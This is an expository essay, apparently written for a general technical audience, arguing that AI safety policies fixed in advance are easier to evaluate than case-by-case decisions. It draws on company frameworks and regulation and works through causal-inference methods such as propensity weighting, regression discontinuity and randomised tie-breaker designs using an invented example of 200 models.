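# Why AI policies fixed in advance are easier to evaluate than case-by-case decisions

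## What it means to fix an AI policy in advance, and what it means to evaluate one

AI companies and governments have to decide which precautions an AI model needs: who may use it, how closely the developer watches that use, how well it guards the model against theft, and whether it releases the model at all. They can publish a rule beforehand (if a model passes this test, these safeguards apply), or judge each model when it arrives. Lawyers, economists and doctors have long argued over rules and judgement in their own fields, mostly asking which gives better decisions. A narrower claim is that a policy fixed in advance is easier to evaluate afterwards, because the reason for acting is recorded before anyone knows the outcome.

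Two AI models from April 2026 show the difference. OpenAI had a published policy, the Preparedness Framework. As Fortune (2026) summarised it, OpenAI would not release a model with a "high" risk rating in an area such as cybersecurity until it had put safeguards in place. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 2 of 10 attempts. OpenAI classified it as High, added safeguards and launched a Trusted Access program. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts, but Anthropic had no published threshold for cyberattack ability. After looking at what the model could do, Anthropic decided to withhold it from general release and give access only to a limited set of partners for defensive work. In its *System Card* (2026), the technical report on the model, Anthropic attributed the decision largely to the model's hacking skills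 and said the decision "does not stem from" the requirements of its own safety policy.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the two cases. Anthropic's decision was the stricter one, so the comparison is no evidence that rules make companies more careful. But outsiders can check whether GPT-5.5's test result and safeguards match the description of the High level, while for Mythos Preview they have the reasons Anthropic gave along with its decision. Because Anthropic had published no threshold, they can't tell whether it would have released a model that finished the attack twice in ten attempts, as GPT-5.5 did.

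### From fixed rules to free judgement

A precommitted policy is a published rule that states, before the facts are known, what a decision-maker will do under which conditions. The condition that leads to the action is called the trigger. Often the trigger depends on a measured quantity, the score, and the action begins when the score reaches a set value, the cutoff. Under a discretionary policy, the decision-maker decides case by case, for reasons that nobody has to state or record beforehand. Most AI policies fall between these two extremes.

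Numerical legal triggers are closest to the fixed end. The European Union's AI Act sets duties for models according to how much computation was used to train them, and *Beyond Training* (2026) describes it as the most concrete threshold regime now in force. Anyone who has the figure can apply the rule without judging whether the model is dangerous, which is also the rule's weakness. In the interviews behind *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), one former researcher at a leading lab called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", and another participant said that the more concrete a line becomes, the less closely it matches the risk it stands for.

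A capability threshold stated in words leaves more to judgement. OpenAI's High level for cyber covers a model that "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", while Google DeepMind's threshold refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale". As Anterola and colleagues point out, a single model could meet OpenAI's wording without meeting Google DeepMind's. Even the company that wrote a threshold can't always tell whether a model meets it. Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview passed its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons. It also conceded that on a very literal reading of its upper threshold, many existing models already gave "significant help". When OpenAI first applied its High cyber safeguards, to the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level and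 was acting because it could not rule this out. Being unable to rule it out is a vaguer test than the published wording suggests.

Further along the scale are rules with an escape clause, which sets out in advance how the rule may be set aside. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, gives a sample clause in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). It lets a developer go on building more capable models despite its own limits if it believes that the risk from competitors is unacceptably high and it has exhausted other ways of preventing it. The developer must then tell its employees, its board and the state authorities that it is invoking the clause and that its work is no longer safe. The clause loosens the rule but still leaves a record of when the developer departed from it and the reason it gave.

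Under comply-or-explain, an arrangement best known from corporate governance codes, an organisation either follows a published standard or publishes its reason for not doing so. The third version of Anthropic's safety policy comes fairly close to this. Anthropic (2026) replaced some earlier requirements with "public goals that we will openly grade our progress towards", and promised risk reports every three to six months that address any gap between its own measures and those it recommends for the whole industry. Outsiders get reasons, but may get them only after the decision, and the company does much of the grading itself. Free judgement is at the far end, as in the decision to withhold Mythos Preview.

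A policy can fix some of its parts in advance and leave others to be decided case by case, so placing the whole policy at one point on the scale can mislead. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework listed the capabilities that would call for action but left the company to choose the action case by case. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes the reverse, a company that promised to delay deployment until it had dealt with the risks but named no threshold at which the delay would start. Anthropic's current policy still lists thresholds for chemical and biological weapons but no longer specifies in advance which tests would show that a model has crossed them. In each case, an evaluator has to guess the part of the rule that is missing.

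### Three forms of AI policy

Precommitment in AI mostly takes one of three forms. One is the safety framework, an AI company's published policy tying safeguards to model capabilities. In a typical example from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the developer commits to tightening security, controlling deployment and monitoring use in real time if a model can meaningfully help novices create and use weapons of mass destruction. Twelve companies had published such policies by December 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), though METR found capability thresholds in only nine of the twelve it compared.

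Statutory triggers are conditions in law, such as an amount of training computation or a number of users, that place duties on developers who meet them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor requested, calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and advises lawmakers to allow for changes to both the metric and the cutoff.

To preregister a test threshold, a tester writes down before the test how it will run and which result will count as crossing the threshold. The practice comes from medicine and psychology, where researchers register their hypotheses and analyses before they see the data. For cyber risk, Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold of a single full completion of the 32-step attack, with a budget of 100 million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes). The budget has to be part of the rule because a tester who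 chose it afterwards could influence whether the model crossed the threshold. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance on the attack by up to 59 percent, with no sign of levelling off.

### Where if-then commitments came from

The idea behind company frameworks took shape in September 2023. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy on the 19th, and in *Responsible Capability Scaling* it described the policy's most notable feature as a commitment to pause whenever its models outgrew its safety procedures. A week later METR, then called ARC Evals, published a general account of such policies. METR wrote that a good policy would name the dangerous capabilities that mark the limit, the protections needed to contain them, the tests that give early warning, the response if a model passes the limit, and how outsiders can verify that all this happens.

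Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy who had worked with METR on the idea, stated it in general form in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024): "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place." If necessary, the developer delays deployment or development until the mitigations are in place. Karnofsky credited the term "if-then commitments" to another paper. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* attributes a recommendation of "if-then commitments" to *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a policy paper in *Science* by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023).

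These early advocates mainly gave reasons other than ease of evaluation. Karnofsky presented the commitments as a compromise between people who expect dangerous AI soon and people who doubt it will ever come, since both can agree on what to do if a given ability appears. He and METR thought the commitments would help companies plan their safety work and give regulators something to build on. The news site Transformer argued that they were the truly evidence-based AI policy, because no restriction would begin until evidence called for it. That argument is about when a rule takes effect, and a rule that waits for evidence of danger can still produce very little evidence about whether its safeguards work.

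METR also hoped that adopting such a policy would be a "strong and reliable signal" of how a developer would behave, and the post *ARC Evals* likewise valued commitments for helping outsiders predict what labs will do. This is the argument from credibility, which holds that a rule is useful if others believe it and adjust their plans. Economists have written a lot about it, mostly in relation to central banks. It is separate from the argument about evaluation, because a promise can be credible without being checkable. Competitors may fully trust a company's promise to "act responsibly", though no one could check whether the company kept it. If the company instead commits to a precise threshold, outsiders can tell when it abandons that threshold, even if hardly anyone believed the commitment. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026. Whatever this did to the credibility of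 such promises, outsiders could identify the change because the earlier commitment was in writing.

### Compliance, action and regime

Whether a policy worked can mean at least three things. The first is compliance, or whether the decision-maker did what the rule said. This was disputed after the release of GPT-5.3-Codex. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without the safeguards against deceptive or sabotaging behaviour that its framework required at the High level, and had thereby broken California's AI safety law. OpenAI replied that those safeguards are necessary only when high cyber ability is combined with the ability to operate independently over long periods, though it acknowledged that the wording was "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026). In July, Fortune (2026) reported that safety experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had complied. The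 written rule did not settle the dispute, but it gave both sides specific wording to argue over. Anthropic could not have faced the same accusation because it had no cyber threshold to breach.

The action question is what the triggered action changed, compared with not acting. For GPT-5.5, it is whether the safeguards prevented attacks that an unrestricted release would have allowed. Even perfect compliance with the policy would not answer this. Using their own illustrative assumptions, Anterola and colleagues calculate that restricted access would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 percent of its level under public access to keep the expected extra harm from such models below a billion dollars a year. They say they have not shown that any existing program achieves this. Finding out would require figures on how often impostors pass identity checks and how often users evade monitoring, some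 of which may not be public.

The regime question is what changed because the rule existed, including how people behaved. A legal threshold on training computation, for example, could lead developers to work around it. *Beyond Training* lists four techniques, identified by Pistillo and Villalobos, for building a highly capable model while staying under such a threshold, including fine-tuning a smaller model and using more computation when the model is run. The list does not show that developers have used these techniques for that purpose. A rule can also change behaviour for the better. Anthropic reports that it developed increasingly accurate filters for dangerous content to meet its own standard, but without a comparable company that lacked such a policy, it is hard to say how much of this would have happened anyway.

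A policy can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. In a 2015 trial in Malawi, researchers offered some pupils, chosen at random, about $9.70 if they finished in the top 15 percent of an exam, and offered others nothing. Imai, Nishida and Okamoto (2026) reanalysed the results in *Evaluating Threshold Policies in Randomized Threshold Designs*. Among pupils near the cutoff, receiving the award raised test scores in the following school year, but the existence of the cutoff, apart from the money, lowered them by more than twice as much, so the overall effect was negative. An evaluator who compared only the pupils just above and just below the cutoff would have missed this harm and recommended the program. Pupils who thought the target was out of reach may have lost heart, although the data do not establish that explanation. Separating the effect of the award from that of the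 cutoff also requires an assumption about how pupils would have ranked with and without the offer.

### Counterfactual, confounding and overlap

Evaluators can often answer the compliance question from documents, because it compares conduct with a text. The action and regime questions require a comparison with a counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same case under the other decision. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 with safeguards, so no one can observe what would have happened without them. Karnofsky's ideal test of whether a model helps people build weapons makes the same kind of comparison. One group of novices gets the model, a similar group does not, and the difference between their results is the model's contribution. Evaluators seldom get a comparison group so easily for a policy.

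Evaluators usually have to compare different cases, which exposes them to confounding, the mixing of effects that occurs when whatever prompted an action also affects the outcome. Companies put the strongest safeguards on their most dangerous models. If those models are then used in more cyberattacks than weaker ones, a naive comparison would suggest that safeguards cause attacks. Similarly, a hospital's best treatment can look deadly if it is given to the sickest patients. Evaluators can adjust for measured differences, but *Regression Discontinuity Approaches to Evaluate Threshold-Guided Interventions in Observational Studies* (2025) warns that in medical data this may leave confounding from unmeasured characteristics. In a discretionary decision about AI, these could include an executive's hunch about a model or a competitor's launch the following week.

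The comparison also needs overlap, meaning that among cases that are otherwise alike, some received the treatment and some did not. Here a fixed rule looks worse than judgement, because a company that follows its rule without exception applies the safeguards to every model above the cutoff and to none below it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the company treated all three GPT-5.6 models, from the flagship to the cheapest, as High in both cybersecurity and biology, so the family has no model without High-level safeguards to compare with the others. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) raises the same difficulty for predictive algorithms in public services, where learning about effects requires that similar people sometimes receive different treatment.

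Case-by-case judgement also produces differences in treatment between similar cases, since two officials may disagree about the same file. But the reason for the difference may go unrecorded and may itself affect the outcome. The argument for fixed rules therefore has to rest on knowing why each case was treated as it was, not on having more comparisons. It also rests on the few cases close to the cutoff, where a model just above the line and a model just below it may differ in little besides their treatment.

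## The statistical argument: why a recorded reason for acting helps

Suppose a regulator has handled 200 AI models and put safeguards on some of them. Its officials found 100 of the models worrying and 100 calm. Without safeguards, 40 percent of the worrying models and 10 percent of the calm ones would cause an incident. Safeguards halve these rates to 20 and 5 percent, reductions of 20 and 5 percentage points, so the true average effect is a reduction of 12.5 points. These numbers are invented, and few evaluators of AI policy will ever have 200 comparable models, but because the true effect is known, anyone can check a method against it.

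### Why the raw comparison fails

Statisticians describe the problem with potential outcomes. Each model has two of them: Y(1) is what happens if the model gets safeguards and Y(0) is what happens if it doesn't, with 1 standing for an incident and 0 for none. Z stands for the decision, 1 for safeguards and 0 for no safeguards. An evaluator sees Y(1) for the models with Z = 1 and Y(0) for the rest, and never sees both for the same model. Writing E for an average over cases, the average effect is

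τ = E(Y(1) − Y(0))

The officials put safeguards on 80 of the worrying models and 20 of the calm ones. On average, this produces the following incidents:

| | With safeguards | Without safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Worrying models | 16 in 80 (20%) | 8 in 20 (40%) |
| Calm models | 1 in 20 (5%) | 8 in 80 (10%) |
| All models | 17 in 100 (17%) | 16 in 100 (16%) |

If nobody wrote down which models looked worrying, the evaluator has only the bottom row, where the incident rate is 17 percent with safeguards and 16 percent without. The safeguards therefore look slightly harmful.

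Peng Ding's textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) shows where the error comes from. The raw gap between the two groups is the effect on the treated cases plus a selection bias:

E(Y | Z = 1) − E(Y | Z = 0) = E(Y(1) − Y(0) | Z = 1) + selection bias

selection bias = E(Y(0) | Z = 1) − E(Y(0) | Z = 0)

The bias is the difference there would have been between the two groups' incident rates if no model had received safeguards. In the example, the 100 safeguarded models would have had a rate of 34 percent without their safeguards, against 16 percent for the others, so the bias is 18 points. The safeguards lowered the first group's rate by 17 points, and adding the 18-point bias to that effect of minus 17 gives the misleading gap of plus 1. More data of the same kind would not remove the bias, and the gap would still be plus 1 with 200,000 models in the same proportions. Assigning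 safeguards by lottery would remove it, because the two groups would then be equally dangerous on average.

### What the record adds

Now suppose the decisions and incidents were the same, but the officials had noted whether each model looked worrying or calm before deciding what to do about it. The evaluator can then make the comparison separately within each group, which gives minus 20 points for the worrying models and minus 5 for the calm ones. The two groups are the same size, so the average is minus 12.5 points, which is the right answer.

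This works under two conditions. Let X stand for the recorded information. The independence condition is that, among cases with the same X, the decision is unrelated to the potential outcomes:

(Y(1), Y(0)) ⊥ Z | X

Statisticians also call this unconfoundedness or ignorability. The other condition is overlap, which in this notation becomes

0 < e(X) < 1

where e(X), the propensity score, is the probability of treatment for a case with record X. In the example it is 0.8 for worrying models and 0.2 for calm ones.

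Officials can respond to danger, as these plainly did, without violating independence, provided that whatever separated the 80 safeguarded worrying models from the other 20 had nothing to do with incidents. That could hold if the office was short of staff in some months, but it fails if an official acted on a bad feeling about particular models and never wrote it down. Ding calls the assumption "fundamentally untestable", because checking it would require counterfactuals that nobody can observe.

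If a known rule bases safeguards only on X, all models with the same X get the same decision. Because the decision doesn't vary among those models, it can't be related to anything else about them. Independence therefore holds automatically, and the evaluator doesn't need to trust anyone's account of their motives. Even an arbitrary rule would meet the condition, such as one that put safeguards on every model whose name begins with a letter from A to M.

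### What a rule without exceptions takes away

A strict rule secures independence but eliminates overlap. Suppose the regulator publishes and follows a rule requiring safeguards on every worrying model and no calm one. The propensity score is now 1 for worrying models and 0 for calm ones. There will be about 20 incidents among the 100 worrying models and 10 among the 100 calm ones, so the raw gap is plus 10 points, which is further from the true effect than the earlier gap. The evaluator knows exactly why each model was or was not safeguarded, but still can't compare models with and without safeguards within either group, because every worrying model has safeguards and no calm model does.

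The strict rule is a better policy than the officials' mixture because it leads to 30 incidents instead of 33, but the evaluator learns less from it.

When overlap is thin, analysts often drop the cases without counterparts, which changes the population they study. Under a strict rule with only two categories, they would have to drop every case. Ding notes that if a case is certain to receive treatment, asking what would happen without treatment may not be meaningful. That could be true of an AI model so dangerous that no regulator would consider releasing it without safeguards.

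### Comparing cases at the cutoff

A finer score can solve this problem. Suppose the officials replace the two labels with a danger score from 0 to 100, and the rule requires safeguards at 50 or above. The 200 models are spread evenly along the scale, with the calm ones below 50 and the worrying ones at 50 or higher. Without safeguards, the incident rate rises steadily from zero at a score of 0 to 20 percent at 50, then more steeply to 60 percent at 100. Safeguards halve the rate at every score. The averages for calm and worrying models are the same as before.

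Write m₁(x) for the average of Y(1) among models with score x, and m₀(x) for the average of Y(0). The effect at the cutoff c is m₁(c) − m₀(c). Above the cutoff every model has safeguards, so the evaluator can observe m₁ there but not m₀. Below it the evaluator can observe m₀ but not m₁. The two observed stretches almost meet at the cutoff. If neither curve jumps at that point, then m₁(c) is the value that the observed incident rate approaches from above, and m₀(c) is the value it approaches from below:

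τ(c) = lim (x↓c) E(Y | X = x) − lim (x↑c) E(Y | X = x)

Everything on the right-hand side is observable. In the example, the incident rate is 10 percent just above the cutoff and 20 percent just below it, so the estimate is minus 10 points. The raw comparison of the same 200 models gave plus 10 points.

This is a regression discontinuity, a comparison of cases just above and just below a cutoff, which Thistlethwaite and Campbell introduced in 1960 to study the effect of a school award. Hardly any cases lie exactly at the cutoff, so evaluators have to include cases some distance away, and the estimate depends heavily on that distance. In the example, simple averages within 10 points of the cutoff are 12 percent above and 18 percent below, a difference of minus 6 percentage points. Within 25 points, both averages are 15 percent and the safeguards appear to have no effect. Widening the window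 increases the bias because higher-scoring models are more dangerous. Analysts therefore fit a separate line on each side and compare the heights of the two lines at the cutoff, which gives minus 10 again. Real data seldom follow straight lines this closely, and Ding recommends reporting the results for several window widths.

The comparison depends on continuity, the assumption that m₁ and m₀ don't jump at the cutoff. Anything else that changes at the same score can violate it. If the law also required developers to report incidents once a model scored 50, recorded incidents might rise at the cutoff even if the safeguards prevented some.

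Developers can also violate the continuity assumption. One whose model is about to score 51 might adjust it to score 49, and developers who do this may be more or less careful than the rest. The sign of this is bunching, where cases pile up just on the favourable side of a cutoff. The economist Justin McCrary devised a test for bunching in 2008, but the test is indirect, and continuity itself is hard to check from data. Publishing a rule in advance makes bunching more likely, since developers can't aim for a cutoff they don't know. A regulator could instead deposit the cutoff with an auditor and keep it secret. This would preserve the record without giving developers a target, but they could no longer plan around the rule.

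### How far the estimate reaches

Even a perfect estimate at the cutoff applies only there. In *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs*, Cattaneo, Idrobo and Titiunik (2019) describe the method as an "extreme case of lack of common support", meaning that treated and untreated cases never share a score. They warn that without further assumptions its result is not informative about other scores. In the example, safeguards lower the incident rate by 10 points at the cutoff but by 30 points for the most dangerous models. Safeguards could instead work at a score of 50 and fail completely against models at 95, and the data near the cutoff would look the same. This is a serious limit for AI policy, because people worry most about the models furthest above the cutoff.

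Using several cutoffs helps somewhat. If different regulators set their cutoffs at 40, 50 and 70, evaluators get an estimate at each of those scores. Extending the estimates to other scores requires additional strong assumptions, as *Extrapolating Treatment Effects in Multi-Cutoff Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2018) explains.

The estimate at the cutoff is well suited to deciding whether to move the cutoff slightly, which is a narrower question than whether the safeguards are worth having at all. *Non-parametric Causal Inference in Dynamic Thresholding Designs* (Ghosh and Wager, 2025) shows that the estimate equals the change in average outcomes from moving the cutoff slightly, divided by the change in the share of cases treated. In the example, lowering the cutoff from 50 to 49 would bring two more models under safeguards and prevent about 0.2 incidents. A regulator who thinks the burden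 of protecting one model is greater than a tenth of the harm of an incident should leave the cutoff at 50.

### Noisy and ambiguous scores

Test scores for AI models are rarely exact, and the consequences depend on whether officials also act on the inexact score or only the evaluator does. Sometimes officials have an exact score and the evaluator has only a rough version. Dong and Kolesár (2021), in *When Can We Ignore Measurement Error in the Running Variable?*, found this in 23 percent of the regression discontinuity papers they surveyed in leading economics journals. The cause was usually rounding or grouping, as when an agency used exact birthdates and the researchers had only birth years. They show that an evaluator can use the rough score as if it were exact, provided that it puts every case on the correct side of the cutoff and that average outcomes change smoothly with the rough score.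 The result is then an average over a wider group, such as everyone born in the cutoff year instead of those born on the cutoff date.

If the rough score puts some cases on the wrong side of the cutoff, the evaluator has to drop the cases nearest it, leaving a gap that economists call a doughnut. Suppose the regulator in the example publishes scores rounded to the nearest ten. Models with true scores anywhere from 45 to 55 all appear as 50, some with safeguards and some without, so the evaluator has to drop about 20 of the most useful models. Dropping cases doesn't solve the problem when errors can be very large or their range is unknown.

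When the officials themselves act on the noisy score, however, two equally dangerous models may score 49 and 51 by luck, and only one gets safeguards, almost as if by a coin toss. Eckles, Ignatiadis and colleagues (2020) turn this into an estimation method in *Noise-Induced Randomization in Regression Discontinuity Designs*. They reanalysed data on 11,306 HIV patients in South Africa, where guidelines called for immediate treatment if a blood count fell below 350. They used repeated blood tests on other patients to estimate the measurement error, which was large enough to make treatment essentially random near the cutoff. Using that randomness alone, they estimated that immediate treatment raised the share of patients still in care a year later by 11 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 to 21.

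The method requires the noise to have a known distribution and to be unrelated to the potential outcomes. Letting a developer retest a model until it scores below 50 would violate this requirement, because luck would no longer decide which side of the cutoff the model falls on. A rule that fixes the number of test attempts in advance therefore helps the evaluator as well as the regulator.

Ambiguity in a threshold is worse than noise. When the threshold is a phrase such as "removes existing bottlenecks", borderline models have no score, so somebody has to decide which side they belong on. Suppose 20 models in the example are borderline. Without safeguards, ten would have a 30 percent incident rate and ten a 10 percent rate, but no record shows the difference. Officials sense it and place the riskier ten above the threshold, where safeguards halve their rate to 15 percent. The other ten stay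 below it, without safeguards, at 10 percent. Comparing the two groups makes the safeguards appear to raise the incident rate by 5 percentage points. The officials' unrecorded reason has biased the comparison between models near the threshold, which is the comparison a regression discontinuity relies on.

### Random exceptions

A regulator can also create the missing comparisons on purpose. The simplest way is to follow the rule most of the time, make exceptions at random and record the probabilities. Suppose the rule still calls for safeguards on worrying models and none on calm ones, but a random draw reverses the decision one time in five. On average, 80 worrying models and 20 calm ones get safeguards, just as under the officials' judgement, and the incidents are the same as in the table. But now the evaluator knows that the exceptions were unrelated to danger, because a random number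 generator chose them.

The evaluator can compare within groups as before, or weight each case by the inverse of the probability of the decision it received. *Bayesian Causal Inference* (2022), a review of the field, gives the formula:

τ = E( Z·Y / e(X) − (1 − Z)·Y / (1 − e(X)) )

A worrying model had only a one-in-five chance of going without safeguards, so each one that did counts as five. After weighting, there are 16/0.8 + 1/0.2 = 25 incidents with safeguards among 200 models, or 12.5 percent, and 8/0.2 + 8/0.8 = 50 without, or 25 percent. The difference is minus 12.5 percentage points. The formula also works when X takes many values and the probabilities differ from case to case, as long as someone recorded them. It becomes unstable when a probability is close to 0 or 1. If worrying models went without safeguards only one time in a hundred, a single unprotected one would count as a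 hundred, and the estimate would depend on whether that one model had an incident.

Henderson, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Ads*, point out that agencies such as the US Environmental Protection Agency may already choose whom to inspect through a mix of random sampling and investigators' intuition, without a formal procedure. They argue that an agency could use a formal procedure with a random component to learn what its interventions achieve while the programme is running, and that mistakes may be easier to find and correct in such a procedure than in ad hoc decisions. They also warn that methods from online advertising can't be transferred to government unchanged, because agencies may have to pursue several objectives at once and may get their results late and in batches.

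The obvious objection to random exceptions is that they allow more incidents, 33 with one-in-five exceptions instead of 30 under the strict rule. The economist Robin Hanson proposed a version with less of this drawback while working on a related problem in futarchy, a form of government he advocates in which betting markets forecast the result of each possible decision. *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* discusses an example by the blogger Dynomight. Coin A lands heads 60 percent of the time. Coin B always gives the same result, with a 59 percent chance that it is heads. Traders place bets on each coin that pay a dollar for heads. The truth about coin B then comes out, and the organisers flip whichever coin has the higher price and refund the bets on the other. A bet on B counts only if B has turned out to be the always-heads coin, so its early price rises far above 59 cents, even though A was the better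 choice given what anyone knew at that point. The price therefore reflects the reason for the decision as well as its effect. Hanson attributes the bias to the order of events, in which traders set the price, new information arrives, and the decision-makers then act on it.

Random decisions remove this bias but can do a lot of harm. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson argues that skipping a change at random is much less harmful than making a random change that nobody wanted, and suggests rejecting "say 5%" of the changes that would otherwise go through. Hanson concedes that some bias could remain in the estimates for the changes that are adopted. Applied to the 200 models, the proposal would leave 5 of the 100 worrying models without safeguards. On average, the other 95 would have 19 incidents (20 percent) and the 5 would have 2 (40 percent). The evaluator would learn that safeguards lower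 the rate by 20 points among worrying models, but would learn nothing about their effect on calm ones.

A reader of the post asked whether the market would have to condition on the decision having been random. The example suggests that something like this is necessary. If the evaluator lumps the five random exceptions together with the 100 calm models, the unprotected models have 12 incidents in 105, or about 11 percent, and safeguards look harmful again. The log therefore has to show which cases were exceptions. With only five exceptions, there is also about a one in three chance that they would have at most one incident in total, which would make the safeguards seem useless.

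Many people would object to leaving even five dangerous models unprotected. A regulator could instead limit exceptions to adding safeguards to some calm models at random. That would prevent incidents rather than cause them, but the evaluator would learn only the safeguards' effect on calm models, which the regulator cares about least.

### Staggered starts and randomised cutoffs

With staggered start dates, no worrying model is permanently exempt from safeguards. The regulator chooses 50 of the worrying models by lot and applies safeguards to them at once, then applies safeguards to the other 50 a year later. If the incident rates in the example are yearly, there will be about 10 incidents in the early group and 20 in the late group during the first year. But the comparison lasts only until the second group starts, so harms that take longer to appear won't show up. The order also has to be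 random, because officials who choose which models go first will probably choose the ones that worry them most, which would bring back the confounding.

Another approach is to randomise only close cases. Owen and Varian (2018), in *Optimizing the tie-breaker regression discontinuity design*, study a design that treats everyone well above the cutoff and no one well below it, and randomises in a band between. When the band has zero width, this is an ordinary cutoff rule. In the example, the regulator could toss a coin for the 40 models that score between 40 and 60. Safeguards lower the incident rate by 10.5 points on average in that band, and the evaluator can estimate this from a true experiment, without assuming continuity at a cutoff. Randomising in the band causes about 0.3 extra incidents across all 200 models, a tenth as many as random exceptions along the whole scale, because a mistake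 about a borderline model does little harm in either direction. The regulator could also draw a separate cutoff for each model at random between 40 and 60. A model scoring 45 would then have a one-in-four chance of safeguards and a model scoring 55 a three-in-four chance, and the evaluator could apply the weighting formula directly.

Randomizing over a wider band of scores gives more information but increases the loss from treating the wrong cases. *A general characterization of optimal tie-breaker designs* (2022) analyzes this trade-off. Tossing a fair coin in the middle band is the best design when scores are symmetric and half the cases are to be treated, but other designs can do much better when scores are lopsided or treatment is scarce. A tie-breaker still assigns safeguards by a published rule, which specifies probabilities for some of the cases.

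### Algorithms as experiments

Cutoffs and lotteries turn out to be two versions of the same thing. Narita and Yata (2021), in *Algorithm is Experiment*, consider any procedure that makes decisions from recorded inputs alone, whether it is a formula for public benefits, a lottery or a machine-learning system. Independence given those inputs follows at once. To find out which effects the data can reveal, they define an approximate propensity score, which is the average probability of treatment in a tiny neighbourhood around a case:

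p(x) = lim (δ→0) of the average of A(x*) over all x* within distance δ of x

Here A(x*) is the probability that the procedure recommends treatment for inputs x*. If suitable continuity conditions hold at the boundaries, an evaluator can learn the effect of the recommendation at x from the data when p(x) is strictly between 0 and 1. Under the strict rule in the example, a model that scores 70 has only safeguarded neighbours, so p is 1 and the evaluator can't estimate the effect at that score. At a score of 50, half the neighbourhood is above the cutoff and half below, so p is 0.5 and the evaluator can estimate the effect. Inside a coin-toss band, p is also 0.5. The result also applies to rules with many inputs, where the cutoff is a complicated boundary instead of a single number.

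Narita and Yata tried the method on the relief money that the US government gave hospitals during the COVID-19 pandemic, when it used a formula to decide which hospitals were eligible. A simple regression implied that every extra million dollars allowed a hospital to take 5.58 more COVID-19 patients. When they used only the variation from the formula, they found that the funding had little or no effect. The simple regression was presumably misleading because needy hospitals were busier and also received more of the money, much as worrying AI models are more dangerous and also more often safeguarded.

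The method also works when decision-makers sometimes override the rule. The evaluator compares cases by what the rule recommended rather than by what officials did, then scales up the difference in outcomes to account for the overrides. Suppose officials apply safeguards to only 80 percent of the models just above the cutoff and to none below it. The incident rate would drop by 8 points at the cutoff instead of 10, and dividing 8 by 0.8 gives the effect on the models for which officials followed the recommendation. This requires that the recommendation affects incidents only through the safeguards, and that recommending safeguards never causes officials to withhold them. Imperfect compliance therefore weakens the evidence about the action but doesn't make it useless. The evaluator still needs the rule's inputs and enough knowledge of the rule to simulate it, so a company's published threshold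 isn't enough without its test results.

### When crossing the cutoff changes later scores

So far each model has had one score and one decision. But regulators and companies test models repeatedly, and safeguards applied after one test can change the result of the next. Ghosh and Wager use the example of Japanese health checks, where patients whose fasting blood sugar reaches 110 milligrams per decilitre are diagnosed with pre-diabetes and given lifestyle advice. If the advice lowers their blood sugar, they are less likely to get the same diagnosis the following year. Some patients who were just under the cutoff the first time go over it later and get the advice then. An ordinary comparison at the cutoff captures the immediate effect of one diagnosis but misses what happens in later years.

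The error can be large. In one simulation, with 12 periods and later results counting somewhat less than early ones, the immediate effect of treatment was 1 and the long-run effect was about 3. Standard 95 percent confidence intervals contained the long-run effect in 3 percent of runs with 500 simulated subjects, and in none with 2,000 or more. The method estimated the short-run effect correctly, so more data only narrowed the confidence intervals around that effect. In a second simulation, based on a model of type 1 diabetes that US regulators have approved, the immediate effect of insulin on the outcome was close to zero, although the long-run effect was positive.

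Ghosh and Wager show that an evaluator can still estimate the long-run result of moving the cutoff slightly, per additional treatment given:

τ = (change in total later outcomes) ÷ (change in total later treatments)

To do so, the evaluator takes every occasion on which a case came close to the cutoff, adds up the later treatments and outcomes, giving less weight to distant periods, and compares the totals for cases just above the cutoff with those for cases just below. The resulting estimate is less precise. In the simulation with a long-run effect of about 3, a typical confidence interval was about 11 units wide with 500 subjects and still 1.2 units wide with 64,000.

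The same feedback could occur in AI. A developer whose model scores 52 might remove dangerous material from its training data, so that the next version scores 45 and goes without safeguards. A comparison of incidents in the months after the first test would miss both the benefit of the cleaner data and any harm from the missing safeguards. Ghosh and Wager's method could in principle count both, given enough models. But it assumes that moving the cutoff would not change how cases respond to their own histories. Developers who design their models around the cutoff would violate that assumption, so the method still answers only the action question, not the regime question.

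### Records without rules

The example shows that a rule is neither necessary nor sufficient for evaluation. The officials at the start judged each model as it came, without a rule, and an evaluator with complete notes could still recover the whole effect. The regulator with a strict rule and only two labels left a gap of plus 10 and no way to correct it.

Following a rule ensures that the record of why officials acted is complete, which good notes alone can't guarantee. Suppose officials recorded only that 100 models looked worrying, though they could tell which 50 were the most dangerous. They safeguarded all 50 of those and 30 of the rest. The incident rate among worrying models would be about 21 percent with safeguards and 30 percent without, so an evaluator would credit the safeguards with a reduction of about 9 points instead of 20. Nothing in the record would reveal the mistake. If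 officials follow a published rule, their private suspicions can't influence which models they safeguard.

Officials who want to keep their discretion can get part of this benefit by writing down a score and their reasons before each decision, and tossing a coin when they are nearly indifferent. In the close cases, the coin toss keeps their unrecorded suspicions from biasing the evaluation. In the other cases, evaluators still have to trust the officials' notes. The evaluation relies on recorded reasons and some variation in treatment. Fixing a policy in advance is one way to get the recorded reasons, but the variation has to come from a fine-grained score, a lottery or a staggered start.

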